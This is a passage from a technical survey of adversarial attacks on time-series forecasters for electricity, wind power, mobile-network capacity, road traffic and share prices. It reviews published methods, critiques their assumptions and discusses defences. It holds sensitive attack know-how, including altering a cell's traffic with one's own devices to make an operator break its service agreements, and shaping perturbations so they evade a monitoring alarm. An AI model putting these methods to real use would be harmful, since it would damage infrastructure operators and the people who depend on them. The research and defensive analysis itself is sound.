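The singular vector is the exact answer only for a Euclidean budget. Most attacks on forecasters cap the change to each reading instead, and the best perturbation then changes every reading by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down. With 96 readings there are $2^{96}$ combinations of signs. Balda and colleagues note that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their shortcut takes the readings in order of their effect on the output, largest first, and chooses each sign so that the new change reinforces the shift built up so far. Like this shortcut, PGD finds a good combination but doesn't guarantee the best one.

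Two cases remain easy. If the attacker cares about a single prediction, the signs of that prediction's weights give the best perturbation, as in the one-step example. If the budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the attacker should change only the reading whose column in $J$ has the greatest length. In the two-step example this is the latest reading, and changing it by 0.1 shifts the forecast by 0.152, compared with 0.168 for the best perturbation of the same Euclidean length. An attacker who can tamper with only one reading may therefore be able to shift the forecast almost as far as one who can tamper with them all.

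All of this treats the forecaster as linear near the clean input, an approximation weather scientists have long used. *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability* (2014) credits the meteorologist Edward Lorenz with introducing singular vectors to study how small uncertainties grow. Forecasting centres use them to build ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions that show how uncertain the weather is. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) builds an ensemble for a neural network by computing its Jacobian and combining the leading singular vectors with random coefficients. The arbitrary sign of a singular vector does no harm there, because an ensemble needs forecasts on both sides of the unperturbed one.

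The approximation gets worse as perturbations grow and forecasts reach further ahead, which is why meteorologists developed the nonlinear version that Pu's group applied to cyclones. A PGD attacker makes the same correction by recomputing the gradient at every step. If curvature makes the upward and downward attacks unequal, the attacker can run both and keep the one that changes the forecast more, though that may not be the one that increases the forecast's error.

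Gradients aren't always necessary either. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, found fast-growing perturbations for Pangu-Weather, another neural weather model, using forward runs alone. They add random noise to the initial state, run the model, measure how the forecast changed, and use the part of that change orthogonal to the earlier perturbations as the next one. After several runs, they have a small matrix from which they can approximate the model's most sensitive directions. The method requires the output to have the same form as the input, so it can't be applied directly to a forecaster that turns 96 values into 48.

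### Forecasts with probabilities

Many forecasters output a probability distribution for each future step instead of a single number. A retailer might learn that tomorrow's demand will average 100 units with a standard deviation of 5. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, adapt the own-forecast objective by comparing expected values:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\; \big\|\mathbb{E}[Y_H \mid x+\delta] - \mathbb{E}[Y_H \mid x]\big\|^2.$$

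Here $\eta$ is the budget and $Y_H$ is the forecast at a set of steps $H$ that the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker interested only in tomorrow evening's electricity demand can leave the other hours out of $H$.

An objective based on expected values misses the damage an attack does by changing the forecast's spread. For example, if an attack leaves the retailer's average at 100 but doubles the standard deviation to 10, the objective above is zero. Yet a retailer that stocks enough to meet demand 95% of the time would now order 116 units instead of 108.

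To capture such changes, Yoon and colleagues define robustness with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which for a single step is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \big|F^{-1}(u) - G^{-1}(u)\big|\,du.$$

$F^{-1}(u)$ and $G^{-1}(u)$ are the values that demand stays below with probability $u$, before and after the attack. For the retailer, the distance is about 4 units. It would also have been 4 if the attack had raised the average by 4 without changing the spread. A forecaster counts as robust if this distance stays below a set limit at every step for every perturbation within the budget.

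They chose this distance partly because an attacker may care about a quantity calculated from the forecast, such as the price of a stock option. If that quantity changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the forecast values, the distance between the full distributions limits how far an attack can move the quantity's expected value. But their definition applies to each time step separately. An attack could leave every day's distribution unchanged while making high-demand days more likely to occur together, which would change the risk of running out of supply over a week.

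Because the definition still compares the model with itself, a defender can guarantee a limit on the shift without knowing the future. Yoon's group propose randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of the input and pools the resulting forecasts. They prove that, under mild conditions, the distance between the clean and attacked distributions is then at most a constant times the size of the perturbation. The guarantee does not limit the clean error, so a smoothed forecaster can be stable but inaccurate.

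In their main experiments, they measure accuracy rather than stability. They attack DeepAR, a neural forecaster that produces sample futures, on data such as exchange rates and road traffic. Instead of maximising the distance from the clean forecast, they pull the forecast towards several chosen values, then report the largest error against the true future among the perturbations within the budget. Building each perturbation doesn't require the true future, but picking the worst result does. If one target lies above the clean forecast and another below, this choice reveals which direction increases the error, which the attacker didn't know. The procedure is a sound stress test for a defence, but it can overstate what an attacker could achieve at forecast time.

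Smoothing usually reduced these errors when the budget was moderate or large, but sometimes increased them slightly when it was small. Adding noise to the training data tended to help at every budget.

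## Estimating the future or the direction of error

An attacker who uses the model's own forecast as the label has no idea which way that forecast is wrong. Finding out takes a separate estimate of the future, $g$. The gap $f(x) - g$ then stands in for the clean error $f(x) - y$, and the attacker pushes the forecast away from $g$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \|f(x+\delta) - g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

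The gradient at the clean input is $2J^\top(f(x)-g)$. This is normally nonzero when the forecast $f(x)$ differs from the estimate $g$, so FGSM and BIM work without a random start. Whether they push in a useful direction depends on how closely $f(x)-g$ matches the actual error.

### The last observed value

The simplest estimate repeats the latest reading for every future step, and for some series this is hard to beat. Suppose a currency trades at 100, a forecaster predicts 102, and the price is as likely to fall as to rise. The best forecast is then 100, so the forecaster is too high by 2 on average, and an attacker can increase the expected error by pushing the forecast up.

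The last reading is a poor estimate of future temperature because temperature follows a daily cycle. If it is 15 degrees at 8 a.m. and the forecast for 11 a.m. is 18, the forecast is higher mainly because mornings get warmer. An attacker who used the last reading in place of the true future would push the forecast up every morning and down every evening, however accurate the forecast was.

Both cases follow from one calculation. Let $\Delta$ be the change the forecaster predicts from the last value, and let the actual change average $b\Delta$. The forecaster's average error is then $(1-b)\Delta$. For the currency, $b = 0$ and the whole predicted change is error. For a well-calibrated temperature forecaster, $b = 1$ and the last value doesn't indicate the direction of the error. If the forecaster underpredicts changes, for example by predicting a rise of 3 degrees when the average rise is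 4, $b$ is greater than 1 and the last value indicates the wrong direction. A small attack in that direction would make the forecasts more accurate on average. An attacker who has recorded past forecasts can estimate $b$ before choosing this method.

### A second forecaster

An attacker can also train their own forecaster. It has to make different mistakes from the target, but it doesn't have to be more accurate. Suppose both forecasters have normally distributed errors of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two forecasts gives the correct sign of the target's error 75% of the time. This falls to 67% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 57% if the correlation is 0.9.

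Forecasters trained on the same history tend to have highly correlated errors because they all miss the same unexpected events. A second forecaster, like any other way of guessing the target's error, helps only if the attacker has data the target lacks or the target makes predictable errors. The extra data might be a fresher reading, a better weather forecast or knowledge that a stadium near a phone mast is about to fill up. Predictable errors arise when an operator keeps using a model after conditions have changed.

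Some forecasters are biased on purpose. *An ultra-short-term wind power robust prediction method* recommends cautious estimates of wind output, because a grid can run short of power if its operators expect too much wind. An attacker who knows that a forecaster is cautious can guess the sign of its error without a second forecaster. Pushing the forecast further down would increase its error. But an attacker who wants to cause a shortage needs an objective that measures harm instead of error, because pushing the forecast up makes it more accurate at first and does harm only once the safety margin is gone.

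### Attacking a live stream

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker on a live stream sees only past data and can alter only data still to come. Waiting gives the attacker a better idea of the future but leaves fewer readings to change.

Overlapping input windows make it harder for the attacker to choose each change. With a window of six readings, each altered reading affects six successive forecasts, and a change that makes the next forecast worse might improve the one after it. To choose well, the attacker would have to estimate the true values for all six forecasts.

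Su and colleagues handle the overlap by adding up the gradients from every window that contains a given reading, which produces one consistent false history. However, their gradients use the true future. With 96 inputs and 96 predictions per window, the calculation for a single reading uses values recorded up to 191 steps later. A live attacker would have to replace all those values with estimates.

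### An attack on mobile-network capacity

In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil design an attack that works within all these limits. Mobile operators forecast how much capacity each cell, the area served by one antenna, will need. Reserving too much wastes money, while reserving too little breaks the service-level agreement (SLA), the operator's promise to its customers, and can lead to penalties.

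The target is DeepCog, a convolutional neural network trained with a loss that reflects these unequal costs. Let $z$ be the forecast capacity minus the actual traffic, on a scale where 1 is roughly the traffic peak. With the paper's settings, the loss is

$$L(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.1z & \text{if } z \le 0 \\ 1 - 10z & \text{if } 0 < z \le 0.1 \\ z - 0.1 & \text{if } z > 0.1. \end{cases}$$

The loss is zero when the forecast exceeds traffic by a margin of 0.1, and it rises slowly at larger margins and steeply at smaller ones. Suppose an attacker can move the forecast up or down by 0.08. If the margin is 0.12, pushing up gives a loss of 0.10 and pushing down gives 0.60. If the margin is 0.30, pushing up gives 0.28 and pushing down gives 0.12, which is less than the 0.20 without an attack. The best direction switches at a margin of about 0.165. The forecast is above the traffic about 97% of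 the time, so knowing the sign of the error is of little use here, and the attacker has to estimate the size of the margin.

At each step, the attacker estimates the next traffic load and queries the forecaster three times, with the current reading unchanged, raised by $\varepsilon$, and lowered by $\varepsilon$. The attacker then computes each forecast's loss against the estimate and uses the reading that gives the highest loss. The method needs no gradients and does not alter earlier readings.

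The attacker changes the reading using their own devices on the network. Sending extra data raises the traffic, and disconnecting devices that normally transmit all the time lowers it. The attacker can measure the cell's traffic with a radio receiver, because phone networks send some control messages unencrypted. Measuring and changing the traffic takes time, so the attack works only if the operator totals traffic over several minutes before each forecast. An attacker who can't query the forecaster can train a surrogate model instead.

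Miermont and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of real traffic. One covers 25 cells in central Milan in late 2013, at ten-minute intervals, with three weeks of data for training and three for testing. The other, released by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 2024, has hourly data from 30 cells, with four weeks for training and one for testing. Each cell had its own model, which predicted one step from the last six readings. The attacker considered only the next forecast, although each change affects later ones too. These are the results when the attacker could change each reading by 10% of the peak and had the better of two simulated estimates:

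| | Milan | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without attack | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average loss under attack | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| SLA breaks without attack | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| SLA breaks under attack | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Average change in forecast | 20.8% | 17.2% |

The forecasts changed by similar amounts in both datasets, but SLA breaks rose much more in Milan, so the size of the change alone was a poor measure of the harm. More of the Milan forecasts were only just above the traffic, so a modest decrease was enough to cause a break.

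An attacker given the true next value raised the Milan loss to 3.1 times its clean level. An attacker using the better estimate raised it to 2.4 times, about two-thirds of the increase achieved with the true value. Even the worse estimate raised the loss more than choosing the direction at random. Doubling the size of the perturbation raised the loss more than improving the estimate did.

These results probably overstate what an attacker could achieve, because neither estimate came from a forecaster. Miermont and colleagues added random noise to the true next value, with an MSE of 0.025 for the better estimate and 0.10 for the worse one. They based the lower figure on published traffic forecasters. But a real forecaster with that MSE would miss many of the same surprises as the target, while the added noise is unrelated to the target's errors. The noise is also proportional to the traffic,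 so the estimates are very precise in quiet hours. Miermont and colleagues call the simulated results an upper bound for an estimate of a given accuracy.

The random attack is also a weak comparison. Since the forecaster aims for a margin of 0.1 and the loss is steepest just below it, an attacker could push every forecast down. This attack needs no estimate of the future and might do well on the Milan data. Without testing it, it is unclear how much of the damage came from estimating the traffic and how much from the known shape of the loss.

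After the attack stopped, the damage was greatest in the next forecast, still noticeable in the one after, and then faded as the altered readings left the window. The altered data could do longer-lasting harm if the operator retrained the model on it. With changes of 20% of the peak, training only on data from the random attack raised the loss on clean data by 0.25, compared with 0.02 for data from the attack that used the better estimate. Miermont and colleagues suggest that well-aimed changes follow a pattern that a model can learn, whereas random ones act as noise. An attacker who estimates the direction of error poorly may therefore do less damage during the attack but more if the model is retrained on the altered data.

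### Reducing the label to a sign

Some attackers can choose a direction without estimating anything. Chen and colleagues use a factor $\gamma$, set to 1 or −1, and search for the input that minimises $\gamma f$, where $f$ is the demand forecast. The attacker picks the sign according to whether a low or a high forecast would do more harm. *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar objective for wind power.

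Jiao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Gradient-Based Wind Power Forecasting Attack Method Considering Point and Direction Selection*, predict the sign of the error instead of the future value. Their attack alters inputs that influence wind power. They argue that earlier gradient attacks pushed forecasts up or down more or less at random. They add one model to select which samples to attack and another to judge the direction. Su and colleagues, who include the method in their benchmark, report that both models are support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of examples with as wide a gap as possible.

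For each selected sample, the direction classifier outputs $\lambda = 1$ or $\lambda = -1$, and FGSM then pushes the forecast up or down:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\lambda\,\nabla_x f(x)\big).$$

When FGSM attacks a one-step forecast, the true label only determines which of these two perturbations the attack uses, as in the toy temperature forecaster example. Knowing the correct sign of the forecast error is therefore as good as knowing the label.

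An attacker can train a classifier to predict from the input whether a forecast will be too high or too low. This involves no label leakage, because the training examples are old forecasts whose true values are already known. The classifier may learn, for instance, that the forecaster predicts too much power when the wind is dropping, even if the classifier could not predict the wind power itself. For a long forecast, however, a single "too high" or "too low" is a crude substitute for the true values, because the error can change direction from hour to hour.

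Selecting which samples to attack can make the direction guesses more reliable and reduce the number of attacks. Suppose a classifier predicts the direction of error correctly 55% of the time overall, but 70% of the time on the samples where it is most certain. If the clean error is 1 and the attack shifts the forecast by 0.2, attacking every sample raises the average squared error by 8%, while attacking only the most certain samples raises it by 20% on those samples.

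Jiao and colleagues tested their attack on two public wind power datasets and nine forecasting models. Compared with existing gradient attacks, it increased the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by about 9% on average. MAPE is an awkward measure of how well the attack judges direction because it divides each error by the actual output. Forecasting 3 megawatts when the turbines produce 1 is an error of 200%, but forecasting 1 when they produce 3 is an error of 67%. An attacker can raise MAPE by favouring upward pushes, even without knowing which way the forecast is wrong, so the 9% increase doesn't show how often the classifier got the direction right.

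### Choosing when to attack

INTARG, by Tokgoz and colleagues, times its attacks using an estimate of how uncertain the next value is. The target is a convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead, and the attacker has access to its gradients. Another model predicts a range for the next value. The attacker calibrates this range by checking how far actual values fell outside it on held-out data and widening both ends accordingly. For example, a range of 2 to 3 kilowatts might become 1.8 to 3.2.

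At each new reading, the attacker compares the width of this range with recent widths. For an attack rate of 10%, the threshold is the width that only a tenth of recent ranges exceeded. The attacker perturbs the input only if the current range is at least that wide, using FGSM, BIM or a version of BIM with momentum. Because the threshold moves with recent data, the attack rate stays roughly constant as conditions change.

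Tokgoz and colleagues describe a wide range as a sign of high confidence, but it normally indicates low confidence, so their rule seems to select the moments when the forecaster is least certain. They rule out waiting for the full data history but don't specify which value the loss compares with the forecast. It can't be the clean forecast, because FGSM and BIM would then leave the input unchanged. It could be the next reading, which would give the attacker the true future, or the last reading, which is the crude estimate described above.

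Moments when the forecaster is uncertain are valuable mainly to an attacker who knows the direction of the error. For a shift of 0.2, this attacker adds 0.44 to the squared error when the clean error is 1 and 1.24 when it is 3. An attacker who guesses the direction at random gains nothing, on average, from the larger error. The width of the forecast range indicates how large the error might be, but not its sign. An attacker who guesses would therefore benefit from choosing uncertain moments only if the forecaster were also more sensitive to perturbations then.

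The tests used two million minute-by-minute readings from one household and about half a million from each of 25 homes in Austin, Texas. Tokgoz and colleagues compared INTARG with an attack that was about as frequent but ignored uncertainty. The forecasters' RMSE under INTARG was up to 2.17 times as high as under the other attack for the single household and up to 2.42 times as high for the Austin homes, with attacks on fewer than 10% of time steps. INTARG's attacks were also harder for a detector to distinguish from clean data.

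However, each RMSE covers only the steps that were attacked, and the paper gives no clean RMSE for those steps. If INTARG picks the moments that are hardest to forecast, its RMSE would be higher even if the perturbations did nothing. The Austin results suggest that this explains much of the difference. When the FGSM budget tripled from 0.05 to 0.15, INTARG's RMSE rose from 0.230 to 0.257, while the comparison attack's rose from 0.098 to 0.161. Extrapolating linearly to a budget of zero gives clean RMSEs of about 0.22 and 0.07. This estimate is rough, since error may not grow linearly with the budget, and the two RMSEs rose by similar amounts with the momentum attack on the single household. Even so, the headline ratios can't be read as the amount of error INTARG added.

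### A predictable error is a correctable one

Anyone who can predict a forecaster's error can use that prediction to improve the forecast. Suppose the errors always have size 1 and an attacker's classifier guesses their sign correctly 60% of the time. When it guesses "too high", the forecast is too high by 0.2 on average. An operator with the same classifier could lower those forecasts by 0.2 and raise the others by 0.2, which would cut the MSE by 4%. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the correction would be 0.8 and the MSE would fall by 64%.

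The same is true of a second forecaster. In the example where two equally accurate forecasters had independent errors, the attacker guessed the sign correctly 75% of the time, but the operator could halve the MSE by averaging the two forecasts. If an attacker often guesses the direction correctly, then either the operator has missed an easy improvement or the attacker has information the operator lacks. As forecasters improve, attackers who rely on public data should find the remaining errors harder to predict.

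Deliberate bias is an exception. A capacity forecaster predicts more traffic than expected to avoid breaking service-level agreements, and a cautious wind forecaster predicts less power than expected to avoid shortages. The operator already knows about these errors, but removing them would also remove the protection they provide. The operator can instead make the margin harder to estimate, for example by restricting outsiders' access to traffic data or adding noise to it, as Miermont and colleagues suggest.

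## Steering the forecast towards a chosen series

An attacker who cannot predict a forecaster's error can instead decide what the forecast should be. A targeted attack pulls the forecast towards a series $t$ that the attacker chooses:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|f(x+\delta) - t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The true future does not appear in this objective. An attacker who wants a power company to buy too little electricity could set $t$ to 80% of the clean forecast. Other attacks set the target to white noise or to a flipped, scaled or drifting copy of the clean forecast.

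The gradient at the clean input is $2J^\top(f(x)-t)$, and the attacker steps in the opposite direction. This gradient is nonzero for almost any target that differs from the clean forecast, so FGSM and BIM need no random start. For the one-step linear forecaster, a single FGSM step towards a much higher target raises the forecast by 0.19, the largest rise possible with a budget of 0.1.

How the target works depends on how far away it is. Expanding the objective gives

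$$\|f(x)+s-t\|^2 = \|t-f(x)\|^2 - 2\,(t-f(x))\cdot s + \|s\|^2.$$

The attacker can't change the first term. If the target is much further away than the attack can reach, the second term dominates, and the best attack moves the forecast as far as possible in the target's direction. For example, targets 10 and 100 degrees above a one-step forecast lead to the same perturbation if both are far out of reach. If the target is within reach, the last term stops the attack from overshooting it.

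### Aiming for the opposite of current traffic

Liu and colleagues, who named the temporal gap in their 2021 traffic study, use a target to get around it. Their Spatially Focused Attack alters one road sensor to disrupt forecasts across a whole network. It pulls the forecast towards the "opposite" of current traffic, a method they call inverse estimation. If a sensor's latest speed is below the dataset's mean, its target is the highest speed in the dataset. Otherwise, its target is the lowest. They also considered using each sensor's latest speed as the label and pushing the forecast away from it, but rejected this because errors in the estimate might weaken the attack.

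The attacker also has to choose which sensor to perturb. The forecasters are graph neural networks, which combine each sensor's readings with those of its neighbours, so one false reading can affect forecasts elsewhere. Liu and colleagues first compute a fixed perturbation that pulls forecasts towards the opposite state whatever the traffic. They apply it to one sensor at a time and count how many sensors' forecasts are then wrong by more than 5 km/h. To avoid trying every sensor, they use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the map coordinates of ten candidates to find new ones and keeps the ten that do the most damage. It found the same sensor as an exhaustive search, in 18 minutes instead of 30.

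Counting wrong forecasts requires the true speeds, but the search uses separate validation data, so there is no label leakage. An attacker could use old records in the same way. The perturbations for the test data depend only on the opposite of the latest readings.

The main test used 200 sensors in California and forecasts 15 minutes ahead. Liu and colleagues changed the chosen sensor's readings by at most about 15 km/h, because speeds in their data often vary by that much. The table gives the relative rise in MAPE for three forecasters, so a 15% rise would take MAPE from 4% to 4.6%.

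| Sensors altered | Change | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest sensor, opposite state | 15 km/h | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Weakest sensor, random noise | 15 km/h | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Best-connected sensor, opposite state | 15 km/h | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| All sensors, FGSM | 2 km/h | 15.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| All sensors, FGSM | 3 km/h | 27.3% | 24.4% | 25.8% |

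Altering one sensor by up to 15 km/h did about as much damage as altering all 200 by 2 km/h. The damage was uneven, and error rose by more than 30% at 17 to 22 sensors. The best-connected sensor was a poor target, perhaps because a network that averages over many neighbours dilutes each false reading.

The effect also spread widely in a second test, on 100 sensors in Los Angeles. With the same 15 km/h limit, error rose by more than 5% at 69 to 82 sensors, depending on the forecaster. With a 5 km/h limit, it rose by that much at 42 to 51 sensors.

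### Why the opposite state worked better

The comparison with noise shows that optimising the perturbation matters, but not whether the choice of target does. To test the target, Liu and colleagues altered all the sensors and found that inverse estimation reduced accuracy more than pushing forecasts away from the latest speeds.

They argue that this is because the opposite state is easier to estimate. The speed measured by a sensor rarely crosses the mean within 15 minutes, so the opposite of the current state nearly always matches the opposite of the future state. They give an error of 0.56% for this estimate, compared with 3.3% when the latest speed is used to estimate the future speed.

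This explanation is unconvincing, because an attacker can make the estimation error zero without learning anything about the future, for example by always choosing 0 km/h as the target. A low estimation error shows only that the target is predictable. The damage depends on how far the forecast moves and whether it moves in the direction of its error.

A more likely reason is that the opposite state gives neighbouring sensors the same target. Suppose a forecaster predicts the speeds at two sensors by averaging their latest readings, then adding 0.5 km/h for one and subtracting 0.5 km/h for the other. If both sensors read 60 km/h, the forecasts are 60.5 and 59.5. To push both forecasts away from 60, the attacker would have to raise the first and lower the second. But changing either reading moves both forecasts by the same amount in the same direction, so the two effects cancel and the gradient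 is zero. With the opposite state, both targets are the minimum speed, so lowering both readings by 2 km/h moves both forecasts 2 km/h closer to their target.

Liu and colleagues hint at something similar when they say that the opposite state gives the optimiser a clear direction. However, their comparison changes both the reference series and whether the attack pushes the forecast away from it or pulls the forecast towards it. Pulling every forecast towards the minimum speed would help to separate the two effects. If that worked as well as pulling towards the opposite state, the attacker would gain nothing from knowing the current traffic.

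The choice of MAPE may also favour the opposite state. This target raises forecasts on congested roads, where MAPE penalises overestimates heavily.

The attacker can't tell from the opposite state which way the forecast is wrong. If traffic is flowing freely but a jam is about to form, the clean forecast may be too high, and pulling it towards the minimum speed makes it more accurate.

### Targets for prices and probabilities

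Some attackers care less about the forecast itself than about a number calculated from it, such as the expected return on a share. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, introduced an attack on such numbers. Their attacker chooses a statistic $\chi$ of the future values and pulls its expected value towards a target:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \phi\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi(Y)\mid x+\delta],\; t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

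where $\phi$ measures distance. The statistic could be the return after ten days, the payoff of an option or the chance that a price reaches a given level.

The gradient is difficult to compute because the expected value usually has no simple formula. The forecaster predicts a distribution for the next value, draws a random number from it, feeds that number back in as if it were a real observation and repeats. Dang-Nhu and colleagues write each draw as

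$$y_i = \mu_i + \eta_i\,\sigma_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and $\eta_i$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Because $\eta_i$ doesn't depend on the input, each simulated future becomes an ordinary function of the input, which software can differentiate. The attacker averages the gradients of 50 simulated futures. An alternative method, which differentiates the probability of each simulated future instead, gives noisier gradients. At a budget of 0.1, the attack using the first method succeeded in 16% more cases.

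The experiments differ in how much they use the true future, and the electricity experiment does not use it to set the target. The forecaster reads a week of hourly consumption and predicts the next day, and the attacker aims for 0.5 or 1.5 times the forecaster's own prediction for the 18th hour. With $\varepsilon = 1.0$, the attack caused an underestimate of at least 20% on 70% of the test samples.

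One experiment on shares tries to turn a "buy" or "uncertain" rating into "sell", or a "sell" or "uncertain" rating into "buy". The rating depends on whether the predicted return is clearly above or below a threshold, and the attack aims for a predicted return 3 percentage points beyond it. Dang-Nhu and colleagues set the threshold to the average true return across all the shares. This relies only slightly on knowing the future, since a real attacker could learn the trader's threshold or use a long-run average instead. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time at a budget of 0.1, which is equivalent to changing 100 prices by 1% each.

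The third target relies on the true future much more heavily. The victim is a trading strategy that buys the shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short those with the lowest. For a share whose true return will be $r$, the target is

$$t = \tau - 0.1\,(r - \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the same average return. If $\tau$ is 0.5% and a share is about to gain 4.5%, its target is 0.1%. A share about to lose 3.5% has a target of 0.9%, so the forecaster will recommend the loser over the winner.

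The paper's main result is that a perturbation equivalent to changing one price by 1.6% can cause trading losses, but the trading attack sets its targets using future returns, which nobody would know yet. Without them, an attacker could reverse the forecaster's own ranking, so that the strategy buys the shares it would have sold and sells those it would have bought. The unattacked strategy gained 0.96% on average when it bought ten shares and sold ten short for ten days, so a complete reversal would cause an average loss of 0.96%. An attacker who knows the true returns can aim for much larger losses.

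### Reaching a series through its neighbours

An attacker who cannot alter a series may still be able to distort its forecast by altering related series. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies this attack on forecasters that predict several related series together. The attacker alters the history of a few series but not the target's. For example, an attacker might distort the forecast for one company by trading only in the shares of several others.

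The attacker may alter at most $\kappa$ series. Finding the best set could mean trying a huge number of combinations, so Liu and colleagues first run PGD on all the series at once, including the target. They then undo the changes to the target and keep only those in the $\kappa$ other series that changed most in total. The weakness of this shortcut is that PGD computes each change with all the others in place, so the changes that are kept may work less well without the rest.

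The second method jointly chooses which series to alter and how. It gives each series a probability of being altered and a normal distribution from which to draw the changes, then adjusts both by gradient descent. The limit $\kappa$ applies only on average, so a particular draw can alter more than $\kappa$ series.

They tested both methods on DeepVAR, a neural forecaster that outputs probabilities, using ten series at a time. The targets were half and double the model's own forecast. They measured the damage with the weighted quantile loss, which scores a range of predicted quantiles against the true value. For electricity consumption, altering one other customer's history raised this loss by 20%, and altering five doubled it. The random method, which altered at most five histories on average, more than tripled the loss.

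The 20% rise is uncertain, because the loss went from 0.29 to 0.34 while the reported error bars were about ±0.2. The attacks alter few series, but they could change each reading by up to half the largest past value. Like Yoon and colleagues, the paper reports the larger of the errors from its two targets, and identifying the larger one requires knowing the true future.

The attacker needs to know how the forecaster links the series. In one test, Liu and colleagues attacked a forecaster that handles a single series, then fed the altered history into DeepVAR. The loss on another series rose from 0.288 to 0.322. It rose to 0.390 when they designed the attack for DeepVAR.

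### Targets that are out of reach

A target may require a pattern that the forecaster can barely produce. The two-step linear forecaster has this problem, because both its predictions depend on the past readings in nearly the same way. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the first prediction by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1, with a Euclidean budget of 0.1. The best perturbation raises the first by 0.016 but also raises the second by 0.005, and the forecast ends up only 5% closer to the target. With the same budget, an attacker who maximised the shift would move the predictions by 0.13 and 0.10.

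An attacker can avoid some of this waste by specifying less. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, attacks share price forecasts by choosing only their slope, since a trader who sees a rising forecast may buy. If $m$ is the slope of the forecast, the attacker minimises

$$L = \begin{cases} c\,e^{-d\,m} & \text{for a rising forecast} \\ c\,e^{d\,m} & \text{for a falling forecast} \\ c\,m^2 & \text{for a flat forecast,} \end{cases}$$

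where $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. The loss needs neither a label nor a target series. For a rising or falling forecast, its derivative with respect to the slope is never zero, so the attack can start from the clean input.

One version measures the slope between the first and last predictions, while the other measures the slope of the line of best fit through all of them. Luszczynski tested both on N-HiTS, a neural forecaster that predicts 20 days of prices from the previous 100. The data were 300-day share price records for 72 large US companies, and the attacker could change each price by up to 2% of the share's median price.

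| | Mean absolute error | Endpoint slope | Best-fit slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Raise endpoint slope | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Raise best-fit slope | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| BIM with true prices | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |

The endpoint attack doubled the forecast's slope while raising the error by only 5%. BIM, which used the true prices to maximise error, raised the error by 57% and barely changed the slope. An operator who monitored only accuracy could therefore miss most of the effect of a slope attack. Luszczynski trained a detector to recognise the altered price histories, but it was right only 52% to 56% of the time.

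Luszczynski argues that it is unrealistic for an attacker to invent a target series for each input. This seems overstated, since one line of code can create a target by adding a rising line to the clean forecast. The slope loss does have the advantage of leaving the level and shape of the 20 predictions free, whereas a target series fixes every value. This lets the attacker use whichever changes the forecaster can be made to produce.

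The experiment gives the attacker some future information, although not through the loss. Luszczynski combined overlapping 20-day forecasts into one 200-day series and altered the whole 300-day record to change the slope of that series. The early forecasts in the series cover days whose prices the attacker already has. An attacker targeting a live forecast could change the slope of only the next 20 days, and these results don't show how well that would work.

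### Changing a decision instead of a forecast

A forecast usually does harm only if someone acts on it, so Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, starts with the decision the attacker wants. Naveiro contrasts this with a 2016 attack by Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, which drives a simple autoregressive model's predictions towards a target series.

In Naveiro's first example, a company can pay 100 to place an advertisement on a web page and earn 0.95 per visitor, so it should pay only if it expects more than about 105 visitors. Without the attack, the forecast is about 80. The attacker adds fake visits during the last 20 time steps before the decision, which pushes the forecast above 105, and the company buys the advertisement. The attacker doesn't need to produce a particular forecast, because any value above the threshold leads to the same decision.

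To stay hidden, the attacker tries to satisfy the company's monitoring system rather than a limit on the size of the changes. The system computes a Bayes factor $H_t$ for each new observation, the probability that the company's model gave it divided by the probability from an alternative model. It then combines recent factors into

$$V_t = H_t \min(1, V_{t-1})$$

and raises an alarm if $V_t$ falls below a threshold. One factor of 0.7 is unremarkable, but five in a row bring $V_t$ down to 0.17. Small changes can therefore cause an alarm if they all point the same way. Among the alterations that produce the desired decision, the attacker looks for the one that keeps the lowest $V_t$ as high as possible. Naveiro approximates the solution by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

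In the second example, a supermarket uses past sales to decide how much of a product to stock for a weekend, and the attacker reduces the order from 136 units to 116. An attack that minimised the Euclidean size of the changes achieved this reduction but would have set off the monitoring system's alarm. The attack designed to account for the monitoring system lowered sales gradually over the three previous weekends, which gave the model time to adapt.

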